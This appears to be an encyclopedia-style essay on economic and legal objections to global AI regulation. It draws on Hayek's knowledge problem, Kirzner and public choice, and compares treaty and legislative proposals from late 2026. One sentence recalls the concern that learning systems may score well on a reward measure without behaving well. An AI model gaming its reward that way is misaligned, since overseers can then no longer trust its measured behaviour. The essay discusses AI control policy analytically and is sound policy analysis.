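# Knowledge-Problem and Jurisdictional-Competition Objections to Global Regulation of the Future

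## What economists object to in global steering of technology

Global regulation of the future is the idea that humanity should decide together, through rules that bind everyone, how powerful technologies develop and what they may change. Some economists and legal scholars oppose it because they doubt that a world body could ever gather the knowledge needed to steer technology well, since that knowledge is scattered across millions of people and much of it does not exist yet. They also fear that global rules would end the competition between governments, which lets people compare countries' policies and leave when their own country's are bad. Both objections predate modern artificial intelligence (AI) by decades, but they matter again because leading AI companies now ask governments to limit what those companies build.

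Both objections are to a *global authority*, meaning a body, or a binding agreement among the states that matter, whose decisions on a technology no jurisdiction can lawfully escape. Such an authority could govern very little or nearly everything. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed only to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s plan for a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational firms reaches further into what governments do. A treaty limiting AI would reach further still, because AI is used in so many other activities. A world government would have a general power to make and enforce law. A few futurists have even imagined an authority that would decide what kinds of minds may come after present-day humans and what those minds may want.

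Opponents of global authority start objecting at different points on this scale. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, takes a middle position in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He supports the Montreal Protocol and the World Trade Organization, which he thinks serve interests many nations share, but rejects the minimum tax because it would suppress useful competition between tax systems. He also warns that strong international institutions can grow into a world state even if no one calls them that.

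### From socialist planning to public choice

The objections grew out of a debate about socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state which owned all the factories and land would have no market prices for them, and so could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves, watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust. Friedrich Hayek, who had worked with Mises in Vienna, shifted the debate from calculation to knowledge. He argued that the facts a planner needs are known only to people on the spot, and that no one can pass them all to a central office. Around 1960, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped develop public choice, the economic study of politics that assumes officials, voters and lobbies pursue their own interests. This raised a separate concern,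 that a planner who knew enough might still serve himself or his friends.

The Soviet economy is the usual example of the knowledge problem. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, count it among the spectacular failures of central planning to bring information together. But it is weaker evidence against global regulation of a single technology than it seems, because Soviet planners tried to run an entire economy and a body that limited one technology would attempt far less. The Soviet Union was also a dictatorship, so it is hard to tell how much information planners lacked because they couldn't gather it and how much because people were afraid to report it.

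Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, defend markets that democratic governments correct where they fail. They expect this combination to outperform any special new institution, even in a distant future full of advanced AI. Somin, a self-described cosmopolitan, favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders because he thinks people should be able to leave, and he opposes world government for the same reason.

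Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University's Center for the Study of Public Choice, takes the sharpest tone. "Regulating Infinity" (2014), an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, begins with the familiar ways well-meant regulation leaves most people worse off, through capture by interest groups, corruption, added cost and slower innovation. His extreme examples are the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. He writes that around 1900 people heard that the efficient scale of organisation was rising fast and that nations which failed to keep up would fall behind, and many of them welcomed vast systems of control. Hanson then discusses a new reason for regulating, which is to stop preferences from changing. He argues that longer lives and faster social change will make the old disapprove of the young more often, and that technology may also make values easier to alter, though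 he is less sure of that. He treats the fear of AI with alien goals as the worst case of this old conflict between generations. He describes some futurists' remedy as "a complete totalitarian takeover of the world" by a superintelligent computer, and expects most social scientists to find this "bonkers".

Hanson's conclusion is modest despite the mockery. He grants that conflict over values will probably grow, and says only that humanity cannot currently coordinate well enough to control it and that he is unsure control would be worthwhile. After readers complained that he had been unfair in describing AIs as descendants, he added a note defending the comparison. He was also arguing against a single machine ruling everyone, which is very different from a treaty that lets inspectors visit data centres. The essay therefore conveys the mood of the complaint well, but understanding the argument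 requires looking at its premises.

### The knowledge objection

1. To steer a technology well, an authority needs knowledge K: what the technology can do, what it costs, who would gain or lose by it, and what people would otherwise invent.
2. Part of K lies scattered among many people, who cannot put all of it into words. Another part does not exist until people experiment, trade and compete.
3. No central body can collect knowledge that its holders cannot state or that nobody has yet produced.
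4. People who decide separately, in markets and under many governments, put more of K to use than a central body can.
5. So a global authority will steer badly, and worse than the arrangement it replaces.

Critics of regulation often leave out the fourth premise, and the argument fails without it. Showing that a regulator is ignorant does not show that anyone else is better informed. Market prices are also incomplete, because they leave out harm to people who took no part in the sale. Goldstein and Salib accept this, which is why they want democratic governments to intervene. Anyone who uses the knowledge objection against a safety rule therefore has to compare what officials don't know about the technology with what buyers and sellers don't know about the damage to third parties.

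How much knowledge an authority needs depends on what it is trying to do. Officials must know that a refrigerant harms the ozone layer and that substitutes are feasible before they ban it. They would need to know things no one has discovered to choose which lines of medical research the world should pursue for fifty years. The knowledge-problem objection is therefore stronger against more ambitious regulation, and most of it may not apply to a narrow prohibition.

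Better computers weaken only part of the knowledge-problem objection. Goldstein and Salib distinguish between putting information together and drawing it out of people, and computers help a central office only with putting it together. A shopper who could never write down her preferences reveals some of them when she picks one product over another at a given price, and on Hayek's stronger view the choice partly creates the information. However fast its computers are, a central office can't process that information until people make those choices.

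A national ministry faces the same difficulty, as does a city council on a smaller scale, because none of the premises is specific to global regulation. But local conditions differ more across the planet than within one country, and global officials know less about each of them, so a single global rule will misfit more cases.

### The competition objection

*Jurisdictional competition* is rivalry among governments for people, firms and capital that can move. *Exit* means leaving a jurisdiction, or moving an activity out of it, instead of trying to change its rules.

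1. Rival jurisdictions try different policies, and outsiders can watch the results and copy what works. They supply experiments.
2. People and firms can move between them, and the threat that they will do so restrains governments. They supply exit.
3. A global authority removes both in whatever field it governs, since one policy applies everywhere and there is nowhere else to go.
4. Elections, courts and federal constitutions inside the authority would not fully replace what it removes.
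5. So its errors last longer, and its power meets fewer checks.

The third premise is close to true by definition, because an authority that a country could lawfully ignore would not be global in the relevant sense. The authority's scope still matters, because a treaty on one class of AI model stops people from escaping the rules on that class by moving to another country but leaves them free to move for every other reason.

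The main dispute is over the fourth premise, on which critics of new global institutions disagree with one another. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy largely as a way of correcting errors. Voters don't have to recognise a good policy beforehand, as long as they notice when things are going badly and vote out whoever is in charge. This works even when people can't move to another jurisdiction, so a democratic global authority could in principle correct itself. Somin doubts that it would. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study policy, and a world government would be harder to follow than any national one. People choosing where to live have more reason to inform themselves, because their decision affects the outcome. Somin also puts little trust in a federal constitution, noting that central power has tended to expand in the United States, Canada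 and Australia, especially in crises. But all three federations stayed free as this happened, so his examples only partly support the premise.

The competition objection also rests on an unstated assumption that an experiment mostly affects the people who live under it. Economists use the term *spillover* for a policy's costs or benefits to people outside the jurisdiction that chose it. A country that sets its business taxes too high loses firms, but most of the loss stays at home. If a country lets a laboratory handle a deadly virus carelessly, it may cause a pandemic, and its neighbours would then suffer from the mistake instead of just learning from it. Somin approves of the ozone treaty and dislikes the minimum tax, which fits this distinction fairly well, though he puts the point in terms of common interests.

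Regulators' lack of knowledge and the loss of competition between jurisdictions are separate objections. People might still have reason to fear a global authority that knew everything, because they could not leave it, while an ignorant authority would do limited harm if anyone could leave. The objections also reinforce each other, because trying rival policies is one way to produce the knowledge that regulators lack. If global regulation ended those experiments, regulators would know less about what to regulate.

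### Compute, frontier models and self-improvement

Applying any of this to AI takes a few technical terms. Developers *train* a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until its output improves. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model a common estimate is

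$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A developer can work out this figure before training starts, and that makes it convenient for lawmakers. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. A *compute cap* is an amount of computing power that nobody may exceed.

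A *frontier model* is one at or near the most capable yet built, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today even if it has not changed. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems designing and building their own successors with little or no human involvement. It matters to both objections because it could shorten the time a government has to notice an error and respond.

### The political position in December 2026

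On 30 November 2026 several of the leading AI laboratories asked for limits on their own products, which businesses usually resist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) starts from the claim that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He wants a US law that would let regulators block dangerous models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he prefers limits based on what a model can do to caps on computing power. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister,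 Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

The two objections apply to these requests to different degrees. A US statute would leave other countries free to do otherwise, so the competition objection barely applies, while the knowledge objection applies in full. Burnham's pact would face both if it bound every state that matters. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would go further than he wants and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

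President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as A News reported in *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also conceded that AI has bad elements that need careful management. China's president, Xi Jinping, had called in the summer for more laws and monitoring, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the summit that international frameworks were overdue, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

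David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the public choice complaint against Amodei. He called the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would put small firms out of business. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, carried his remarks and noted that no new law had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Amodei's outline would cover only frontier companies, which answers part of the charge but does not help a young firm that hopes to become one. The request alone cannot settle his motives, since a company might ask for the same law out of fear or to gain an advantage.

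No binding treaty fills the gap. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states. By September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh reported in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Even in force, the convention would create a conference of the parties with no power to impose sanctions. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July to found that organization, with its seat in Shanghai. Whatever powers that treaty grants, most states have not signed it. On autonomous weapons, 128 states agreed on 21 November to work toward an accord by 2028, but the United States, Russia and Israel resisted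 any binding commitment, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The United States and China have gone no further. In September they discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included that commitment.

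## Dispersed knowledge and what a regulator cannot collect

Any body that enforced a pact on AI would need to know something about AI, and critics who cite Hayek argue that it could never know enough. "Knowledge" covers at least four things here, though these critics usually treat it as one. A regulator has a decent chance of collecting some of them but no chance of collecting others.

### Four kinds of knowledge

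*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) started the argument with examples of people who rely on local facts, such as a shipper who makes his living from the otherwise empty journeys of tramp steamers, and an estate agent who knows about opportunities that will be gone in a week. Hayek argued that such facts can't reach a central office as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to the decision. Prices let people respond to these facts without a central office collecting them. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of people use less of it without learning why.

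Hayek conceded in the same article that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command *scientific* knowledge, though he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts, and that science is a small part of what an economy needs to know. Whether an AI model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus is mostly a question about general facts, and the answer is much the same in Nairobi as in Oslo. An authority that stuck to such questions would mostly need the kind of knowledge Hayek thought experts could have.

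*Tacit skill is* knowledge that people use but can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi said that we know more than we can tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and an engineer may sense that a training run is going wrong before she can point to the number that shows it. A regulator who asks either of them for a written report will get very little of this knowledge, far less than an apprentice who works next to them for a year.

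*Knowledge that competition creates* is stranger, because nobody has it beforehand. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that people have to find out through competition which goods are scarce, and even which things are goods at all. For example, nobody knows how many parents would pay $30 a month for an AI tutor until somebody offers one.

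Hayek admitted that this makes his theory hard to test. If no one knows in advance what competition will find, no one can measure how much it missed. He thought the theory could be checked only by comparing societies that rely on competition with societies that don't, and that the former had clearly done better. That comparison is decent evidence against centrally planning a whole economy, but much weaker evidence about a single prohibition, since every successful market economy already has many prohibitions.

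*Inventions nobody has made* are unknown to everyone, including firms, so regulators are at no special disadvantage here. A company can learn what buyers want by putting a product on sale, but it can't find a missing idea that way. The advantage of a decentralised system is that it lets more people try to invent things.

### Why a faster computer does not help much

Hayek's later argument doesn't depend on computers being too slow. In 1935 he had argued that planners could not solve all the necessary equations in a lifetime, and Lange replied in the 1960s that a computer could now do it in less than a second. But Hayek began the 1945 article by granting that if someone had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". In the 1968 lecture he even accepted that people could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge that anyone had or could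 acquire were fed into one computer, but he didn't think anyone could collect that knowledge.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, applies this to AI by distinguishing several meanings of "bounded rationality", the idea that human reasoning has limits. Some economists mean that people have all the information and time they need, and optimise correctly within limits such as budget or brainpower. Davidson thinks AI is very likely to solve that version of the problem. Herbert Simon, who coined the term, meant that people use rules of thumb because the world is uncertain, and more calculation doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Davidson concludes that AI cannot make central planning work, relying on a definition by the economist Lynne Kiesling that covers tacit skill as well as "emergent" knowledge, which exists only while people are acting and trading.

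This seems right about emergent knowledge but overstated for tacit skill. Language models learned to write idiomatic English from examples, without anyone stating the rules that good writers follow. So a machine can learn some skills that the people who have them can't describe, as long as using those skills leaves a record.

### Kirzner's four perils

Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, turned Hayek's account of discovery into a critique of regulation in *The Perils of Regulation* (1979). He thought that people in markets constantly make mistakes and correct them. When the same product sells at two prices, someone can buy at the lower price and resell at the higher one, which closes the gap. Kirzner argued that regulation can disturb this process in four ways.

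1. Officials see a fault and assume it will last unless they act, so they overlook a correction that the market was about to make. Kirzner called this the *undiscovered* discovery process.
2. Officials can't imitate the process themselves, because no profit leads them to errors they haven't noticed. This is the *unsimulated* discovery process.
3. Rules keep newcomers out or forbid things they might have tried, which gives the *stifled* discovery process.
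4. Rules create new ways to make money that would not otherwise exist, such as lobbying for an exemption or designing a product to fall just outside a legal definition. Kirzner called this discovery *superfluous*.

Kirzner (1982), in *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process*, argued that even selfless officials couldn't know the correct price or quantity of anything. He was more worried that their controls would block activities that nobody had thought of yet. *The Perils of Regulating COVID–19* applies his categories to pandemic policy, argues that the policy led to both stifled and superfluous discovery, and recommends many overlapping centres of decision. Discovery was stifled in February 2020, for example, when federal rules kept many American laboratories from using their own coronavirus tests while the official one was faulty.

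The perils don't all apply equally to dangerous technology. Kirzner judged markets by how well they serve the people who take part in them. A firm that overcharges its customers creates an opening for a rival, but a laboratory that endangers strangers does not, because the strangers aren't its customers. So there is much less reason to expect the market to correct that fault, unless the law makes the laboratory pay for the damage. Stifling, however, is a serious worry for AI, which has an unusual number of uses that nobody has thought of. It is also nearly impossible to measure, because no one can count the inventions that a rule prevented, so neither the rule's defenders nor its critics can show whether there were few or many.

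### What a committee could have known in 2015

Suppose that governments had set up a world committee in 2015 to steer AI research. The committee would have seen neural networks getting good at recognising images, and a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play Atari games. The leading networks for language read one word at a time. A sensible committee would probably have backed games and put little money into predicting the next word on an enormous scale. Potts (2025), in *Governing Hyperobjects*, traces today's AI from the transformer, through large language models, which Potts dates to 2019, to agents that act on their own. Researchers did not publish the transformer, a neural network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another, until 2017.

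A committee in 2015 might have got the broad direction right. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would eventually do more than anything else to speed up medical research. A committee that listened to him would have done well, but nobody at the time could reliably tell him apart from equally confident people who were wrong. This is Hayek's problem of choosing the experts. Public funders do sometimes choose well. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, began a programme on neural networks in 2004, when most of the field had lost interest in them. But it was one funder among many, and if it had been wrong, others would have continued with other approaches.

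Dangers were easier to foresee than methods. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described ways in which learning systems could go wrong, for example by scoring well on the measure meant to reward good behaviour without behaving well. That worry applies to systems built by methods none of them had heard of at the time. So the committee would have been bad at choosing research, but it could have drawn up a useful list of things to test for.

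Potts is more pessimistic about regulation of any kind. He argues that a regulator has to stand outside a system and have a model of it, and that AI is now too spread out and too entangled with everything else to allow either. But he also says that any particular AI model in use is easy to single out and regulate. A treaty on frontier models would mostly regulate particular models.

Expert forecasts of AI progress also give little reason for confidence in a committee. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median AI expert said 2030, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on earlier questions, said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Experts have also overestimated the speed of progress. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural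 networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals still train and employ them.

These errors may go in opposite directions for a reason. An olympiad score depends on general facts about a model, while replacing a radiologist also depends on hospital routines and malpractice law, which are local facts that an AI researcher is badly placed to know. Two examples can't establish this explanation, but they suggest that a regulator should avoid rules that depend on predicted dates. Testing each model as it appears takes much less foresight.

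Bad forecasts by experts also don't show that markets forecast better. Google's researchers published the transformer, but Google seems to have misjudged its own invention. It helped that another company could try the idea, and OpenAI used it to make the first hugely popular chatbot.

### Whether AI could do the gathering

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, thinks AI changes the balance between the centre and the market, though mostly not by making planners smarter. Acemoglu (2023) describes "AI socialism", the idea that AI would let planners run an economy well, as a superficial critique of Hayek. One of his reasons is that a planner who knows more can do more harm. Stalin had enough information in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as he could from Ukraine, where five million people starved.

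More fundamentally, Acemoglu argues that the market itself may be getting more centralised. He worries that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same AI model, and that a few companies could control it. He named Google and Microsoft, though the list would be slightly longer now. If he is right, leaving AI companies alone doesn't protect the dispersed decision-making that Hayek valued, and governments may have to regulate to keep it. This is a good reply to people who cite Hayek against regulation in general, but it supports competition policy more than a global authority, which would also centralise decisions.

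Goldstein and Salib challenge the idea of an AI planner mainly by distinguishing between eliciting knowledge and aggregating it. They add that a planner would have to outperform the market. By a standard theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market without market failures is already Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so any case for intervention has to start from a market failure. This argument doesn't help much against AI safety rules, because harm to outsiders is a market failure. It also doesn't answer Acemoglu's worry about companies centralising information.

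AI might do the eliciting as well. If everyone had an AI assistant that knew their habits, a central office could poll the assistants and collect many local facts and probably some tacit skill. But if the answers decided who got what, people would want their assistants to exaggerate. Markets discourage exaggeration because buyers have to pay. The office would also still know nothing about how people would choose between products that nobody has offered. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* suggests, more modestly, that AI could give regulators more reliable predictions of whether a rule will work. That sounds plausible for rules that resemble earlier ones, but much less so for new technology.

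Inventions are a special case because AI might make them. If AI systems end up doing most AI research, new methods will appear first in a few data centres. A regulator still couldn't predict these methods, but it would know where to look for them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Only a handful of firms build frontier models, compared with the thousands that use tin, so much of the relevant knowledge isn't very dispersed. A regulator could get a lot of it by putting people inside the firms that build the models. Amodei proposes doing this with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Amodei wants legislation to include them, together with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

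Embedded evaluators address what the economist Roland Fryer describes as the hardest part of regulating. A regulator often can't see an AI developer's true costs, motives or daily activities, and the developer knows this and behaves strategically. An evaluator who reads internal messages and sits in on meetings can see much of the daily activity and learn local facts, such as that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline. If she works next to the engineers long enough, she can acquire some of their tacit skill. Motives are harder to discover, because people can move awkward conversations to places she can't observe. She may also come to like her colleagues too much to report them.

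The evaluator then has to pass on what she knows. She can't write down her tacit knowledge any more than the engineers can, so an authority in another country would receive a summary that leaves out much of the detail. Hayek's answer was to leave decisions to the person on the spot. Here that would mean letting the evaluator stop a training run, which is the sort of discretionary power he distrusted in officials.

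Evaluators also see little of what happens once millions of people are using a model. Depp argues in *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* that AI's most important uses and dangers often become known only through use. Evaluators can test for dangers that someone has already thought of, but they can't observe customers' choices before customers make them, and they will miss inventions that happen elsewhere.

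A global authority would find all this harder than a national one would. Its inspectors would need to work in both American and Chinese laboratories, where they would learn secrets that each government wants to keep from the other. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, but he doesn't propose such inspections.

### Forbidding instead of planning

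The last reply builds on the point that a ban takes less knowledge than a plan. A body considering a ban has a fairly small question to answer. Let $p$ be the probability that an activity causes a disaster, $L$ the loss if it does, and $B$ the value of everything good that a ban would prevent. If the ban would remove the risk entirely, it is worth having when

$$pL > B.$$

The body needs only a lower bound on $pL$ and an upper bound on $B$ for this. People can keep using their local facts and tacit skills for everything that remains legal, without having to report any of them to an office.

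Even some firm believers in the knowledge problem accept prohibitions. The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* argues that bureaucrats have no idea what AI is for, since neither its developers nor its customers know yet. But it endorses general rules against killing people, poisoning them and inciting violence. Those rules forbid outcomes, whereas a ban on a type of AI model forbids a method before it has hurt anyone, and also stops people who would have used it safely.

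Kirzner's worry about stifled discovery applies here, because $B$ includes the value of inventions that nobody has made. Suppose a disaster would cost \$10 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected loss is \$10 billion, so the ban is worth having if it prevents less than \$10 billion of benefits. If the chance is really 1 in 100,000, the limit drops to \$100 million. An authority that can't say which probability is closer to the truth, and has only a vague idea of $B$, doesn't know whether to impose the ban. Its ignorance matters less when the danger is large and well established, or when people have good substitutes for what they lose. A cap on computing power requires further knowledge, since someone has to decide how high to set it.

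A regulator that forbids an activity does not need to collect most of the local facts, tacit skills and customers' choices involved in it. But a ban does not reveal future inventions, and it can prevent them.

### Whether any government can know enough

The strongest version of the objection in the current AI debate is *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, a 2026 International Center for Law & Economics article by Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group. Depp argues that government cannot regulate AI effectively at all, because neither federal nor state regulators have the knowledge "to determine what AI should become" and because politics would turn limited oversight into expansive control. The second reason is a public choice argument and would apply even if officials knew everything.

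Officials can't determine what AI should become, but this doesn't support the objection's conclusion, because many kinds of regulation don't require them to. Legislators can require a company to test whether its model can break into computers without deciding what AI is for. Similarly, officials in 1900 could forbid drunk driving without knowing what cars would become.

The article's argument also depends on someone else knowing better than a regulator. Depp would rely on customers, reputation and competition. Customers quickly find out whether a chatbot gives them reliable answers, but they usually cannot find out whether it helped a stranger plan an attack, and they have little reason to pay for that information.

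Regulation can also be a way of finding things out. An agency that made companies report accidents, for instance, would learn about failures they would prefer to keep quiet. In *Regulating into Uncertainty*, Hurwitz and Manne (2023) ask why the US Congress, if it knows enough to pass a law, leaves agencies to write the rules. Their subtitle calls regulation a "discovery process", Hayek's phrase for competition. Manne founded the centre that published Depp's article.

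Depp may not hold the position that the article's flat "no" suggests. According to his own organisation's summary, he doesn't want AI to exist in a regulatory vacuum, and he asks policymakers for humility and flexibility. This milder position is much easier to defend. It is a good argument against a world body that picks research directions, but is compatible with putting evaluators in laboratories and with a few narrow bans.

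## General rules versus discretionary commands

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek cared less about how much a government does than about how it does it. He could accept factory safety laws, and even bans on some products, if they took the form of general rules, but he objected to officials deciding what particular people may do. He would therefore have judged a narrow ban very differently from a regulator who approves projects one at a time, even if both stopped the same dangerous AI model.

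### What Hayek meant by a law

Hayek thought that a law in the full sense has to be *general*, applying to people the lawmakers don't know, in cases that haven't come up yet. It also has to be *known beforehand*, well enough for people to predict what a court would decide. And it has to be *equal*, binding the people who make and enforce it along with everyone else. A law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour meets all these conditions.

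A *discretionary command* is an official's case-by-case decision about what a particular party may or must do. For example, a police officer might stop every car and let through only those whose journeys seemed important to him. A speed limit is a general rule. A driver can plan around it as a fixed condition, and only she needs to know why she is travelling. The officer has to find out about every journey and decide which ones matter, so commands run into the knowledge problem far more than general rules do.

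Hayek thought that a law becomes more like a command as it specifies more of what people must do. He accepted laws that single out a class of people, such as surgeons, if people both inside and outside the class find the distinction reasonable. He also accepted permits, as long as anyone who meets conditions fixed in advance is entitled to one.

Hayek admitted that a general rule can still be terrible. He expected oppressive general rules to be rare because lawmakers have to live under their own laws. That safeguard is weak for AI, since hardly any legislator or voter will ever train a frontier model, or notice what forbidden models might have done for them. Hayek's test is therefore useful for identifying what kind of power an authority has, but not for deciding whether a particular ban is worth having.

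### What he allowed an international body to do

Hayek applied the same distinction to international bodies. He wrote "The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism" (1939) when many people hoped that a federation of states would keep the peace. He argued that goods, money and people would move freely inside such a federation, so no member state could prop up prices or protect an industry by itself. The federal government couldn't do these things either, because its citizens would have too little in common. Hayek doubted that French peasants would pay more for fertiliser to help the British chemical industry. He concluded that government would have to do less at every level. The federation would need the power to stop its members from interfering with the economy in certain ways, but not the power to plan in their place.

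The last chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) extends this argument to the postwar world. International planners would have to decide whose development comes first, and since nations share no standard for deciding that, the planners would have to impose their choice by force. Hayek did want an international authority, but its main power would be to block nations from harming their neighbours, under rules that define what a state may do.

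Opponents of AI treaties therefore can't cite Hayek against every supranational power, though supporters can't simply claim him either. He was thinking mostly of harm that governments do to one another through armies and trade barriers, whereas an AI treaty would restrain private firms from doing something that might never hurt anyone. The treaty would probably also rely on export controls for computer chips, and Hayek wanted an international authority to prevent trade restrictions.

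### Five proposals between rule and command

Current proposals for limiting AI differ greatly in how much discretion they give officials. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes controlling the chips that train and run AI. Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to Common Dreams. Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* both appeared on 30 November.

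| Proposal | Reach | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | International, led by the United States and China | No training above $10^{24}$ FLOP; runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval | Which smaller runs to approve, which research to forbid, when to move the thresholds or end the halt |
| Aguirre's caps | Mostly international for bans | Ceilings on the computing power used to train and run AI | Where to set the ceilings, and when to renew permission to run a model |
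| Sanders–Casar bill | National | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until Congress regulates it | Whether a system surpasses human intellect, and which AI counts as advanced |
| Amodei's principles | National | Risk assessments, testing, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | Whether a risk is unacceptable, which models must wait, and whether to extend the wait |
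| OpenAI's evolving limits | Shared standards for developers everywhere | That a developer must show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold | Where the thresholds lie, and which safeguards are sufficient |

The MIRI treaty's upper threshold is the closest of these to a law in Hayek's sense. A developer can check whether a training run complies before starting it, and no official has to ask what the model is for. The threshold is also very strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$, so nobody could legally train either again from scratch.

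The rest of the treaty gives officials much more to decide. For runs that need approval, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. A whitelist reverses the ordinary legal rule that people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and it would block methods that nobody has thought of yet. The treaty would also forbid research that advances toward superintelligence. Governments would enforce this partly by interviewing the researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms would otherwise make up for the missing computing power.

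The treaty would also treat countries unequally. Its thresholds would bind developers everywhere, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The drafters want few parties to have a say in changes so that the council can act quickly. A Brazilian company would therefore be subject to thresholds that two foreign governments could change.

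Aguirre, a physicist, draws a distinction close to Hayek's. He separates developments that governments must prohibit, above all a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful AI that they must manage. He argues that prohibitions need definitions as crisp as possible, while management involves many grey areas and needs strong institutions. But one of his tools could enforce either general rules or discretionary commands. Chips could carry out only a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission, and a "governor" could switch off a model by withholding that permission. If renewal were automatic below a published ceiling, the chips would just enforce a rule. If an official could refuse renewal for any reason, that official would have an almost complete power of command.

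The Sanders–Casar bill has the simplest aim of the five, and its ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities is general and equal. But the ban is hard to predict, because a developer may not know until after training whether a model violates it. Current models already outperform most people at mathematics but fail at things a child can do, so someone would have to decide which abilities count. The MIRI treaty has the opposite problem, because its threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to what a model can do.

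Amodei's proposal combines fixed duties with broad powers for officials. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and authorities could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities would have to follow a clear procedure. An agency would also set the capability thresholds, and Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for them.

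His waiting period looks more like a rule. A much more capable model couldn't help improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. The delay would give human researchers time to study the model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. But an agency would have to decide whether a model was capable enough to trigger the wait, and it could extend the wait. A company could plan around a fixed 90 days much more easily than around 90 days that an agency might extend to 200.

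OpenAI's proposal leaves the most open. Its limits on superintelligence could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. As its main measure OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which captures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

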